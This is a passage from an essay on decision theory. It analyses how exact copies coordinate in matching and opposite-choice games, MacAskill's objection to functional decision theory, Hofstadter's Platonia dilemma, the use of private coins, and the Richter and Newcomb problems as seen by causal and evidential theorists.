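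Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics require the consultants to recommend a Nash equilibrium, so in the prisoner's dilemma the consultants, unlike superrational advisers, would recommend defecting. But before advising anyone to cooperate or defect, a consultant has to identify which button does which, and can do this from the payoffs alone.

### Crossed wires

The payoffs can do this only if players know which payoffs go with which of their own buttons. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma on panels that look identical, each with a left and a right button. On one panel, the left button is for cooperating and the right is for defecting, and on the other these are reversed. Both copies know this, but neither knows which panel they have.

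If both press left, one cooperates and gets 0, while the other defects and gets 5. Neither knows which payoff they will get, so each expects 2.5. The same is true if both press right.

If one presses left and the other right, the two panels produce the same act. Either both players cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. These are equally likely as far as the players know, so each expects 2:

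| | Copy presses left | Copy presses right |
|---|---|---|
| **You press left** | 2.5 | 2 |
| **You press right** | 2 | 2.5 |

This is the matching game again, where each player expects 2 points, plus another half point if they both press the same side. Without information about the wiring, the players no longer face a dilemma. Two exact copies will press the same side, and they may as well pick it by alphabetical order. Each then expects 2.5 points, half a point less than if both could choose to cooperate.

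If each panel now has a small light above its cooperating button, the copies can again reason about cooperating and defecting, and if both cooperate, they press buttons on different sides. Their situations are no longer strictly identical, because one sees the light on the left and the other on the right. They will still both cooperate or both defect as long as their reasoning depends on what the buttons do and not on which side they are on.

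The payoffs determine which penny game the crossed wires produce. Pressing the same side gives each player, on average, the mean of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. Pressing different sides gives the mean of the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and two defectors get 2 each instead of 1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the players now expect 2 from pressing the same side and 2.5 from pressing different sides, so the crossed wires produce an opposite-choice game. The copies should toss independent coins if they have them, which raises their expected payoff from 2 to 2.25.

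With the chicken payoffs given earlier, copies average 0 each if they press the same side and −5 each if they press different sides. They would also get 0 each if both knowingly yielded, so when they press the same side, not knowing the wiring doesn't lower their average payoff, although one driver always comes out ahead of the other.

### Three or more options

The penny games have only two options, which matters. In a game with three options, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3, and both win if their numbers match. If we swap the names of Column's 1 and 2, the players win when one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2, or when both choose 3.

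Both players can read the same description of this game, so exact copies can face it. After the renaming, 3 is the only number that wins when both players choose it, so the copies win by choosing 3. Superrational reasoning leads to a clearer choice here than in the original game, where all three numbers were equally good if both players chose the same one, and the copies needed a tie-breaking rule.

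Other renamings fail the test. Suppose we rename Column's options in a cycle, so that Row's 1 wins with Column's 2, Row's 2 with Column's 3, and Row's 3 with Column's 1. Row reads that 1 wins with the other player's 2, but Column reads that 1 wins with the other player's 3, whereas exact copies in identical situations would have to read the same thing.

For a matching game with any number of options, the test compares *u*₁(π*b*, *a*), which is a win only if π*b* is *a*, with *u*₁(*b*, π*a*), which is a win only if *b* is π*a*. These agree for every *a* and *b* only if doing the renaming twice restores every original name. Such a renaming consists of separate swaps and leaves the names of any other options unchanged.

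Each swap pairs two different options, and no option is in more than one swap. If the number of options is odd, at least one is therefore left unswapped, and two copies win if they both choose it. So a renamed matching game that copies can face is always winnable when the number of options is odd. For example, if players in the penny games could also choose the edge of the coin, two copies could still win after heads and tails were swapped for one player, by both choosing the edge.

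With four options, there are 24 ways to rename Column's, including leaving them all unchanged. Ten of these restore the original names when applied twice, and only three of those ten change every option's name. One of the three swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Copies can face the resulting game, but they can't win it by choosing the same number. If they have independent coins, they should first use whatever tie-breaking rule they share to pick one of the swapped pairs, say 1 and 2. Each then tosses a fair coin to choose between those two numbers. They win half the time this way, compared with a quarter of the time if each chooses among all four numbers with equal probability.

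## Two calculators with opposite signs

The payoffs of the matching game don't determine which of a copy's choices counts as "the same", so a player must know something more about the copy. In the decision theories that grew out of superrationality, two players do the same thing when they run the same computation and get the same output.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows the exact starting state of both machines, but hasn't done the multiplication, is still unsure what they will display. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, the two displays should be independent for this person, who already knows every possible common cause. But anyone who learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 will conclude that the Venus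 one does too. Yudkowsky therefore adds the unknown result of the multiplication to the diagram, as if it were a common cause of both displays.

Timeless decision theory treats an agent's decision like this multiplication. The agent chooses as if it were setting the result for itself, its copies, and any other computation that depends on that result.

Functional decision theory works in much the same way. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as a successor to the standard theories, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an agent's link to her twin in the prisoner's dilemma as a kind of control. The agent controls her own algorithm, so she also controls her twin's, because they are the same algorithm.

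Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. To distinguish this from ordinary correlation, they imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking is a sign of the lesion, but the lesion doesn't compute anything about the smoker's decision. The agent therefore ignores the correlation and smokes, although she takes her twin's choice into account.

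To use this theory in the penny games, she must also know which act each output produces for her and for her copy. Suppose the shared function returns 0 or 1, and Row plays heads on a 0 and tails on a 1. If Column does the same, the copies win the matching game. If Column plays tails on a 0 and heads on a 1, they lose the matching game but win the opposite-choice game.

### MacAskill's objection

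William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is such a fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4.

If a minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign land, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In MacAskill's view, whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the displays, and no deeper fact settles it.

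He applies this to Newcomb's problem, where functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor has simulated the agent. If we can choose how to read the simulation's symbols, we can also choose whether it runs the agent's algorithm. Our choice of reading then determines whether the theory supports taking one box or both.

A good account of when two physical processes perform the same computation would answer the objection. But most accounts map physical states to computational states, and MacAskill points out that there can be many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might run the agent's algorithm under one of them, and she would then have to choose as if she were also determining what that part of the economy does.

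The foreign calculator's signs are like the swapped names in the penny games. If the two calculators played those games, with "minus" and "no minus" as their options, they would always lose the matching game and always win the opposite-choice game. If we know that their signs always differ, we can predict this without deciding whether they run the same algorithm.

### How defenders have replied

One commenter under MacAskill's post called the calculators "clearly isomorphic", as if they merely used different numbering systems. Similarly, an agent might output "one-box" while her simulation outputs "une boîte". The agent and her simulation would also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences don't matter in Newcomb's problem. The commenter proposed using whichever interpretation is relevant to the problem.

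This works for Newcomb's problem because the story determines how to interpret the outputs. The predictor is reliable and fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. So whichever output leads the predictor to fill the box must correspond to taking one box.

The penny games don't determine an interpretation in this way. Suppose one copy says "heads" or "tails" and the other says "face" or "pile", the French words for the two sides of a coin. Pairing "heads" with either French word preserves the payoffs. "Face" is the correct translation, but the payoff table gives no reason to prefer it. The commenter is right that the outputs are isomorphic, but there are two isomorphisms, and a player needs to know which one describes the copy's behaviour.

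Defenders can also point out that Yudkowsky and Soares define dependence in terms of functions, not algorithms. Two calculators with different designs can compute the same function. But if we treat a function as a rule from the keys pressed to the symbols displayed, we can tell that MacAskill's calculators compute different functions without interpreting the minus sign, because 2 + 2 gives 4 on one and −4 on the other.

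But an agent who therefore ignored the foreign calculator would lose information, because she can work out exactly what either calculator shows from the other's display. A defender could reply that the foreign calculator still depends on the ordinary function, since it computes the usual answer and then reverses the sign. But we could equally describe the ordinary calculator as reversing the foreign one's answer, and both descriptions lead to the same predictions about the displays.

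Yudkowsky's formulation allows for this because it includes computations that depend on the agent's computation as well as those identical to it. However, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges gaps in how to handle computations that depend on other computations or whose correlation with them is uncertain.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, conceded that the theory's lack of an account of what would follow from a different output was "obviously a big challenge". But he thought we already need facts about which computation is running, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggested that claims about what would follow could be subjective, like the probabilities a Bayesian assigns in a decision problem. This makes the theory easier to defend, but what would follow then depends partly on the agent's beliefs, when it was supposed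 to depend on whether the algorithms are the same.

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek has since discussed the same gap. He notes that functional decision theory requires a theory of counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose first part is impossible, such as a claim about what would happen if a fixed function returned a different output. He also notes that the theory's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of these conditionals. He argues that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely applies to human agents but may apply to artificial ones.

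### The same movement or the same mark

Perhaps we can avoid questions about computation by saying that copies do the same thing when their acts are physically alike. Suppose each player has a panel with a button marked "heads" on the left and one marked "tails" on the right. Two exact copies make the same movement and press buttons with the same mark, so they win the matching game and lose the opposite-choice game.

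Suppose somebody swaps the marks on Column's panel without changing what each mark means. If both copies press the left button, they make the same movement but press different marks. If both press "heads", they press the same mark but move in different directions.

If the copies pick the first mark in alphabetical order, both press "heads" and win the matching game. If they press the button on the left, they choose opposite marks and win the opposite-choice game instead. We can't work out which game they will win just from knowing that they are physically alike. We also need to know whether they respond to the marks or the positions.

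A similar problem arises without any written names. Two copies are in rooms that are mirror images of each other, so one has a lamp on the left and the other has it on the right. Each is told to go left or right. If both go left, they make the same turn, but only one walks towards the lamp. If both walk towards the lamp, they turn in different directions. "Go left" and "go towards the lamp" are equally good descriptions of doing the same thing.

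We might try to make the likeness complete by mirroring the second copy too. Her heart is on the right, and she has spent her life in a mirrored world. The laws of physics are the same for mirror images, apart from some subatomic processes we can ignore here, so she moves exactly as the first copy's reflection would. When the first copy goes left, the second goes to what we call the right, but she calls it "left" because she learned the word in her mirrored world.

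If the organizer judges both copies by our left and right, they always go different ways, so they lose the matching game and win the opposite-choice game. If the organizer goes by what each copy calls "left", the results are reversed, even though the copies move exactly as before. So even when the copies are perfectly alike physically, we need a convention for which of one copy's directions corresponds to which of the other's.

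### Pairing by evidence

An interpretation of the copies' algorithm supplies such a convention, but a player who wants to predict the copy can't use just any interpretation. Suppose Row and Column are exact copies with identical panels, and Row interprets Column's "tails" as heads. Row plays heads in the opposite-choice game, expecting Column to play "tails" and the payoff to be 1. But Column also plays "heads", so both get 0. Row's prediction is false even if MacAskill is right that the symbols have no correct interpretation in themselves.

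An interpretation is useful to Row if it correctly predicts which of Column's acts will go with each of Row's own. Row could instead start from the evidence about how the two players' choices correlate, and pair the options accordingly. On this third answer, Row doesn't first have to decide whether the players run the same algorithm or make the same movement.

Let *P*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that Column chooses *b* if Row chooses *a*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Row's payoff. The expected payoff from *a* is then:

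*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over all of Column's options *b*

For exact copies in identical situations, without independent coins, the probability is 1 when *b* has the same name as *a* and 0 otherwise.

If we again rename Column's options with a permutation π, the payoff from *a* and *b* becomes *u*(*a*, π*b*). The probability becomes *P*(π*b* | *a*), because renaming an act doesn't change how likely Column is to perform it. The new sum has the same terms as the old one in a different order, so the expected payoff from *a* stays the same.

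This table gives Row's payoff in each penny game under each correlation:

| | Column always chooses the same name | Column always chooses the other name |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching game** | 1 | 0 |
| **Opposite-choice game** | 0 | 1 |

Renaming Column's options takes us from the top-left entry to the bottom-right entry, and both are 1. The two games in *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* correspond to the two entries on the left. These games have the same correlation but different payoffs, so their different results are not a paradox.

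However, the correlation is now a separate input that the payoff table doesn't supply. Suppose Row knows that Column's choice is perfectly correlated with her own, but thinks Column is equally likely to choose the same name or the other one. Heads and tails are then worth one half each in both games, as they would be against a stranger who picks at random. Knowing that the correlation is perfect doesn't help Row unless she also knows which options it pairs. She could learn this from one earlier pair of choices, just as entering one sum on both of MacAskill's calculators would show how their signs are related.

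Row can still calculate an expected payoff from weaker evidence about Column's choice. If Row thinks that Column will choose the same name with probability *s*, whichever side Row picks, the matching game is worth *s* and the opposite-choice game is worth 1 − *s*. The probability of a match may also depend on which side Row picks. Suppose Column plays heads 90 per cent of the time when Row plays heads, and tails 60 per cent of the time when Row plays tails. Row should then play heads in the matching game, which has an expected payoff of 0.9, and tails in the opposite-choice game, which has an expected payoff of 0.4.

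These calculations use correlations as an evidential decision theorist would. Functional decision theory doesn't accept every correlation as a reason to act, as the lesion example shows, so it still needs to distinguish a copy's choice from a mere statistical sign. MacAskill's objection still applies to that distinction. Demski, however, questioned whether dependence on a shared computation is any harder to learn about than ordinary causation. He suggested that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it directly controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers.

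If two copies always pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, their past choices don't show what happens when one of them picks tails. And if Row is already certain to play heads, the usual formula for conditional probability leaves *P*(*b* | tails) undefined, because it would divide by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar exception in Newcomb's problem, where standard evidential theory recommends taking one box unless the agent is already certain of taking both. Row has to use knowledge of how the copies are built and what they respond to in order to work out what tails would be worth.

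## The Platonia dilemma and copies that toss coins

If two copies need to make different choices and nothing tells them apart, they have to choose at random. Hofstadter knew this when he proposed superrationality in a 1983 column, which opens with a game where twenty like-minded people all lose if they all do the same thing.

In Hofstadter's story, S. N. Platonia, an Oklahoma oil trillionaire, writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may reply within 48 hours by sending a telegram with their name on it. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players don't know who the others are, Platonia will withdraw the offer if anyone tries to find out, and the winner must agree not to share the money.

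In the Platonia dilemma, a superrational player expects all twenty players to choose alike, but nobody wins if they all send a telegram or all stay silent. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a die and send a telegram only if it lands on a particular face.

Suppose *N* players each send a telegram with probability *p*, and their dice land independently. A given player is the only sender with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), and any of the *N* players could be that sender. The chance that somebody wins is therefore:

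*Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

The slope of this expression has the same sign as 1 − *Np*, so the chance rises until *p* reaches 1/*N* and falls after that. The best common probability is 1/*N*, which produces one telegram on average. The chance that exactly one arrives is then:

(1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − 1)

For twenty players with twenty-sided dice, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is about 38 per cent. No telegrams arrive 36 per cent of the time, and two or more arrive 26 per cent of the time. Each player has just under a 2 per cent chance of winning the billion dollars, worth about $19 million on average. As the number of players grows, the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. With two players it is one half, the same as in the opposite-choice game, although both players win in that game.

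Hofstadter ended the column with a real lottery. Readers could enter as many times as they liked, and the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. He later guessed that about 10,000 people had thought about it carefully. A second entry would only shrink the prize, so their best die had about 6,667 faces rather than 10,000, which gave an expected prize of nearly $520,000. If they had all rolled such a die, one or two postcards would probably have arrived. Hofstadter received more than 2,000, some asking for a googolplex of entries, and the prize shrank to practically nothing. We can't tell how many readers rolled a die, because those who lost their roll had no reason to write in, though a few wrote anyway.

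### Why obey a bad roll?

A player who rolls badly in the Platonia dilemma cannot win without sending a telegram, so they may see no reason not to send one anyway. Hofstadter replied that someone who does this never really decided to abide by the die. Players who doubt their willpower can imagine a button marked R, for "roll", which rolls the die and irrevocably either sends their name or doesn't. Hofstadter thought superrational players could manage without the button.

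This explains what obeying the die involves, but not why a player should obey it. If the other nineteen obey their dice, a player who sends a telegram regardless wins 38 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, so Hofstadter's solution is not a Nash equilibrium. *Superrational types* shows that every equilibrium of this game has at least one player who is certain to send a telegram. If no player were certain to send, anyone who sent a telegram would have some chance of being the only sender, so every player would do better to send than to stay silent.

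A superrational player can answer that the others face the same temptation. If a bad roll is a reason to send a telegram, everyone will send one and nobody will win. But the player could also roll again. If everyone who rolled badly does this, each of them has about a 0.7 per cent chance of winning, which is better than none. Before anyone has rolled, however, a plan that allows two rolls cuts each player's chance from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent. The superrational argument therefore recommends a single roll beforehand, but a second roll after a bad one. The R button prevents this. Without it, superrational players hold back only if they stick to the plan that was best before they rolled.

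The opposite-choice game doesn't have this problem. Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium there, so you gain nothing by ignoring your own coin. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that in a symmetric game where all players get the same payoff, the best common strategy is always a Nash equilibrium.

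Their theorem doesn't cover the Platonia dilemma, because only the sender gets the money. It would apply if the players split the prize equally. A player who sent a telegram after a bad roll would win if none of the other nineteen sent one, which has probability 0.95^19. A player who stayed silent would win if exactly one of the others sent one, which has probability 19 × 0.05 × 0.95^18. These probabilities are equal, because 19 × 0.05 is 0.95, so a player would gain nothing by disobeying the die. Players in the original dilemma are tempted to disobey it because Platonia bans sharing.

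### Two listeners and two concerts

In another of Hofstadter's examples, this one without dice, you and your friend Jane have almost identical taste in music, and two concerts are on at the same time. You can't bear to miss Concert A, but you are curious about the violinist at Concert B. If Jane went to B, her report would be nearly as good as going yourself. But she will choose A for the same reasons you do. If her taste were different enough for her to choose B, you would be less interested in her opinion.

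Hofstadter was making a point about the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector hopes that others who reason the same way will cooperate. His example also resembles the opposite-choice game, since you and Jane would each like a report on the concert you missed. In the penny game, a different choice by the other player is worth 1 to you however alike you are, but with the concerts, the likeness that makes Jane's report valuable also makes her less likely to go to B. As a rough model, let *s* measure how alike you are, and suppose that her report is worth *s* to you and that she goes to B with probability 1 − *s*. Your expected value is then *s*(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is one half and zero when she is your copy.

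You and Jane could each toss a coin, but then either of you might miss the concert you most wanted to hear. Whether this is worth the risk depends on the payoffs.

### When tossing coins helps

Consider any symmetric game with two players and two options. Let *R* be each player's payoff if both choose option 1, and *P* their payoff if both choose option 2. If they choose differently, the player who chose option 1 gets *S* and the other gets *T*. If both choose option 1 with probability *p*, using independent coins, each can expect:

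*W*(*p*) = *Rp*² + (*S* + *T*)*p*(1 − *p*) + *P*(1 − *p*)²

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, call the strategy that maximizes this a co-action equilibrium. Here are the results for three games, with cooperating and heads as option 1:

| | Expected payoff | Best *p* | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 + 3*p* − *p*² | 1 | 3 |
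| **Matching game** | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| **Opposite-choice game** | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A coin helps only if the players' average payoff when they choose differently, (*S* + *T*)/2, is greater than both *R* and *P*, the payoffs they can get by choosing alike. In Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, that average is $2.50 and *R* is $3, so certain cooperation is best. If a lone defector got $8 instead of $5, superrational players would cooperate with probability 3/4 and expect $3.25 each, more than the $3 from certain cooperation.

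Sasidevan and Sinha contrast such mixed solutions with Hofstadter's reasoning, in which they say all players always choose the same action. They overlook the Platonia dilemma, and Hofstadter also checked mixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. They also wrongly claim that the co-action equilibrium is always unique. In the matching game, choosing heads with certainty and choosing tails with certainty do equally well.

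Private coins, which land independently, narrow the gap between the copies' payoff in one penny game and their payoff in the other from 1 to one half. No choice of *p* narrows it further without lowering the payoff in the matching game.

More options would make differing easier. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies players who choose independently with the same probabilities. Such players can guarantee that they match, but not that they differ. Two players with *K* options differ with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*, which is 0.9 when there are ten options. If twenty players each had to pick a different number from 1 to 20, they would succeed about once in 43 million attempts. The Platonia dilemma is much easier because only one player has to choose differently from the others.

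Even so, copies can sometimes do better by not tossing coins. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that each get 1 if they all choose *a*, or slightly more if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*. If they all follow the same strategy, they can reach the second outcome at most 39 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for Platonia's telegrams. They should all choose *a* unless the second outcome gives each of them more than about 2.6.

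Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a similar trade-off in experiments with language models. They gave each model open-ended prompts, such as to name a letter or a city, and rewarded it either for matching another instance of itself or for differing from it. The instances agreed 72 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching and 27 per cent when rewarded for differing. For human pairs the figures were 31 and 3.5 per cent. More randomness in the models' output made them better at differing and worse at matching. Players who pick at random from just 26 letters agree less than 4 per cent of the time, so the models were far from the best common strategy for differing.

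People don't seem to look for a best common probability either. In *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, Berger (2018) had 434 students, in groups of 22 to 72, choose between a low and a high prize. One randomly chosen member of the minority won the prize they had picked. If everyone follows the same strategy, the best one is to choose the low prize more than three quarters of the time, so that those who choose the high prize are usually the minority. Only 41 per cent chose the low prize when the prizes were €50 and €60, and 25 per cent when they were €20 and €100. Berger suggests that people may compare what happens if everyone makes the same definite choice, but that the calculation with probabilities is too hard to guide them. These results don't count against the strategy for copies or ideal reasoners, because the students were neither.

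### Coins that land alike

The formula for *W*(*p*) assumes private coins. With shared randomness, both coins always land alike, so the copies never choose differently. The expected payoff becomes:

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*P*

This is an average of *R* and *P*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Mixing therefore gains nothing in any of these games, including those where private coins would help.

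Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a slightly different game, played by two perfect duplicates in duplicate environments in a deterministic universe. Each gets 0 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they choose differently. One commenter pointed out that if each tossed a fair coin, they would seem to get 1.25 on average, more than the 1 from both choosing option 2. But in a deterministic universe, duplicates in duplicate environments must get the same toss. They would get 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5, which is half a point less than if both chose option 2. Schwarz agreed, and said he had left out mixed strategies only for simplicity.

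The copies' coins can also be partly correlated. If two fair coins land alike with probability *a*, copies who each follow one coin win the opposite-choice game with probability 1 − *a*. If the coins always landed on opposite sides, the copies would always win, but using such coins would be much like giving the copies different numbers.

In the Platonia dilemma, some players might share a die while others have their own. If the players shared dice in pairs, each pair would send either two telegrams or none, so nobody could win. If nineteen players shared one die and the twentieth had a private one, only the twentieth could win, with a probability of at most 1/4 if everyone followed the same strategy. Identical processors in a network have a similar problem when they try to choose a leader, although they can also exchange messages. According to *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking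 Distributed Computing* (2021), if every processor is linked to every other, whether they can choose a leader depends only on the greatest common divisor of the sizes of the groups that share a source of randomness.

### What copies with private coins have in common

Two players with private coins can still be copies, since neither can tell their situation from the other's until the coins land. After that, one may have seen heads and the other tails, so their situations are no longer the same.

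In a deterministic universe, the coins can land differently only if something else was already different, perhaps a slight draught in one of the rooms. So the players were never perfect physical duplicates in identical surroundings, even if neither could have noticed the difference. If the laws of nature involve chance, the coins can land differently without any earlier difference. For example, two perfect duplicates could each watch a radioactive atom for a minute, and only one of the atoms might decay.

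The superrational argument works even without perfect physical duplication, as long as the players reason alike about everything they can notice and any hidden difference affects only their coins. But its conclusion has to change from "we will make the same choice" to "we will follow the same strategy". As Sasidevan and Sinha note, players who share a mixed strategy needn't take the same action.

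"The same strategy" can still mean either one shared random draw or a separate draw for each copy. We can model the copies as one player who moves twice, without remembering the first move or knowing which move this is. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) distinguishes a mixed strategy, which makes one random draw at the start, from a behavioural strategy, which makes a new draw at each move. With a single draw, the player can choose heads twice or tails twice with equal probability, like copies with a shared coin, whereas a new draw each time sometimes produces one of each, as it would for copies with private coins.

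For players who remember their own moves, the two kinds of strategy can produce the same results. This is no longer true of forgetful players, as *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains. A standard example is a driver who passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether this is the first or the second. The driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both. If the driver goes straight on with probability *x* at each exit, deciding afresh each time, the expected payoff is:

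*x*² + 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Schwarz's duplicates would get exactly this if they had private coins and each chose option 2 with probability *x*. The expected payoff is highest when *x* is 2/3, where it is 4/3. If the driver made a single draw at the start, the expected payoff would be at most 1, and the same is true of the duplicates if they shared coins. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) makes the general point that a player who may face the same decision twice without knowing it can often gain from deciding afresh each time.

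Private coins don't remove the need for a pairing either. If Row plays heads with probability 0.9, a copy who follows the same strategy by name also plays heads with probability 0.9. If we pair heads with tails instead, the same strategy for Column is to play tails with probability 0.9. In the opposite-choice game, the first pairing gives an expected payoff of 0.18 and the second gives 0.82. The pairing matters unless both players toss fair coins. Ballestero and colleagues prove that choosing every option with equal probability is the only strategy in these games that depends neither on the names of the options nor on which player is which. Copies who used this strategy would expect one half in both penny games, so renaming would no longer matter, but they would give up half a point in the matching game.

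## Richter's button and the causal objection

In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist defects against her copy because her choice doesn't affect the copy's. She can stand by that decision afterwards, but in the 1980s the philosopher Reed Richter devised a game in which she can't stand by either choice.

Schwarz, in *Ah, sh, push it!*, retells it with payoffs in euros. You and another person are in separate rooms, and each of you has ten minutes to push a button:

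| | The other pushes | The other doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **You push** | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| **You don't push** | 100, 100 | −1000, −1000 |

As in the penny games, both players always get the same payoff. They do best by choosing differently, as in the opposite-choice game, but here they can tell the two options apart by their payoffs, so the names cause no confusion.

Schwarz then supposes that the other person is an atom-for-atom copy of you in a duplicate room, and that the universe is deterministic. You can now be certain that you will get 10 euros if you push and lose 1000 if you don't. An evidential decision theorist therefore pushes.

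A causal theorist who expects to push also expects her copy to push. She reasons that if she held back, the copy would still push, and they would both get 100 euros instead of 10. But if she decides to hold back, she can be certain that the copy is holding back too, so she thinks she would be 1100 euros better off pushing. Either choice looks wrong to her as soon as she has made it. On some accounts, every option in such a case is equally rational. Schwarz finds this hard to accept when one option is certain to lose her 1000 euros.

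### If only one copy had chosen differently

Schwarz came to Richter's game through a simpler one of his own, the game for two duplicates whose payoffs match those of the forgetful driver:

| | Column chooses 1 | Column chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row chooses 2** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Exact duplicates can get only 0 or 1 each, so option 2 seems clearly better. Schwarz wanted causal theory to recommend it but couldn't see how. Suppose both duplicates choose option 2. To work out what would have happened if Row had chosen option 1, we imagine her choosing it in a world otherwise as close as possible to the actual one. In a deterministic universe, her different choice requires a small miracle in her brain just before she chooses. Nothing in Column's brain has to change, so Column still chooses option 2 and they get 2 each. By this test Row should have chosen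 option 1, although she knows no such miracle will occur.

Schwarz wondered whether Row should consider only the worlds she thinks might be actual. The duplicates choose alike in all of them, so option 2 would be better. But a causal theorist would find this repair very hard to accept, because in the prisoner's dilemma it would leave only the outcomes worth 3 and 1, and she would have to cooperate.

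Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that a player can't strike outcomes from a payoff table just because she is certain they won't arise. She would also need to know that the objective chance of the other player's act depends on her own act, which it doesn't when the two choose independently. On this view, the third step of the superrational argument is wrong to discard the outcomes where the players differ, because a player who expects the other to match her choice still can't affect what the other does.

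Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, illustrates the confusion with a sum. He imagines having won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is slow at arithmetic but always right. Before adding up, he can truly say, "If I'm going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." But it would be silly to mark $130 in order to get an extra five dollars, because the total is $125 and he would get nothing.

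Gibbard was writing about opponents who foresee each other's strategies, but his example also bears on Hofstadter's analogy with long division. The schoolgirl who corrects 49 to 39 rightly changes her belief about what is in the other children's envelopes, but her choice of number doesn't depend on what she would like them to contain. A superrational player who picks C because two Cs pay better than two Ds seems to base the choice on what they would like the other player to pick.

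I think this is a serious problem for Hofstadter's ideal reasoners and a smaller one for copies. Someone who marks $130 out of greed hasn't done the sum, so her answer is no longer evidence of the total. An evidential theorist therefore wouldn't mark $130 either. But an exact copy's choice will match yours however greedily you reason, because the copy is just as greedy.

In another of Schwarz's variants, the other player may not be a copy, but he is ideally rational and is certain that you are too. If pushing is the only rational choice, you can be certain that he will push, so you would get 100 by not pushing and only 10 by pushing. Evidential theory now agrees with causal theory, since an irrational choice by you is no evidence that he will choose irrationally. But if it can also be rational not to push, you can't be certain what he will do, and pushing is better if the chance that he won't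 push is more than about 7.6 per cent. So neither theory gives a settled answer for ideal reasoners, though evidential theory does for copies.

### Newcomb's problem with a replica as predictor

Lewis argued that the disagreement about copies is the same as the one about Newcomb's problem. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves their thousand. In Newcomb's problem, you may take a thousand dollars, and you get a million if and only if someone has predicted that you will leave the thousand.

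Lewis removes the differences between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma one at a time. A prediction made during or after your choice would work as well as one made beforehand, provided that you can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that someone could have used to predict your choice. Watching a replica of you is such a process, and the replica might be a pattern of beads on an abacus or the other prisoner.

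So a person who leaves the thousand because the predictor is reliable holds the same view as a person who cooperates because the other prisoner is like them. Lewis, who would take the thousand, held the opposite view of both problems. Hurley and Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ significantly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their disagreement with Lewis matters less here, because the other player is an exact copy and therefore as good a predictor as one could want.

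Lewis's method also works for the opposite-choice game. In Death in Damascus, a problem Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the city it predicted. You survive only if you choose the other city. If we replace Death's prediction with a copy's choice, you face the same decision as a player in the opposite-choice game, because you win only by differing from something that reliably matches you. Death wants to find you, whereas the copy would be happy to miss you, but your decision is the same if both are equally good at matching you.

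### Deliberating about the button

A causal theorist may change her mind several times before she acts. Harper describes a model of this by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Someone facing Death in Damascus at first thinks it 60 per cent likely that she will stay. She therefore thinks it about 60 per cent likely that Death is in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look safer, and she starts to lean towards going. She stops changing her mind only when she is equally inclined to stay and to go.

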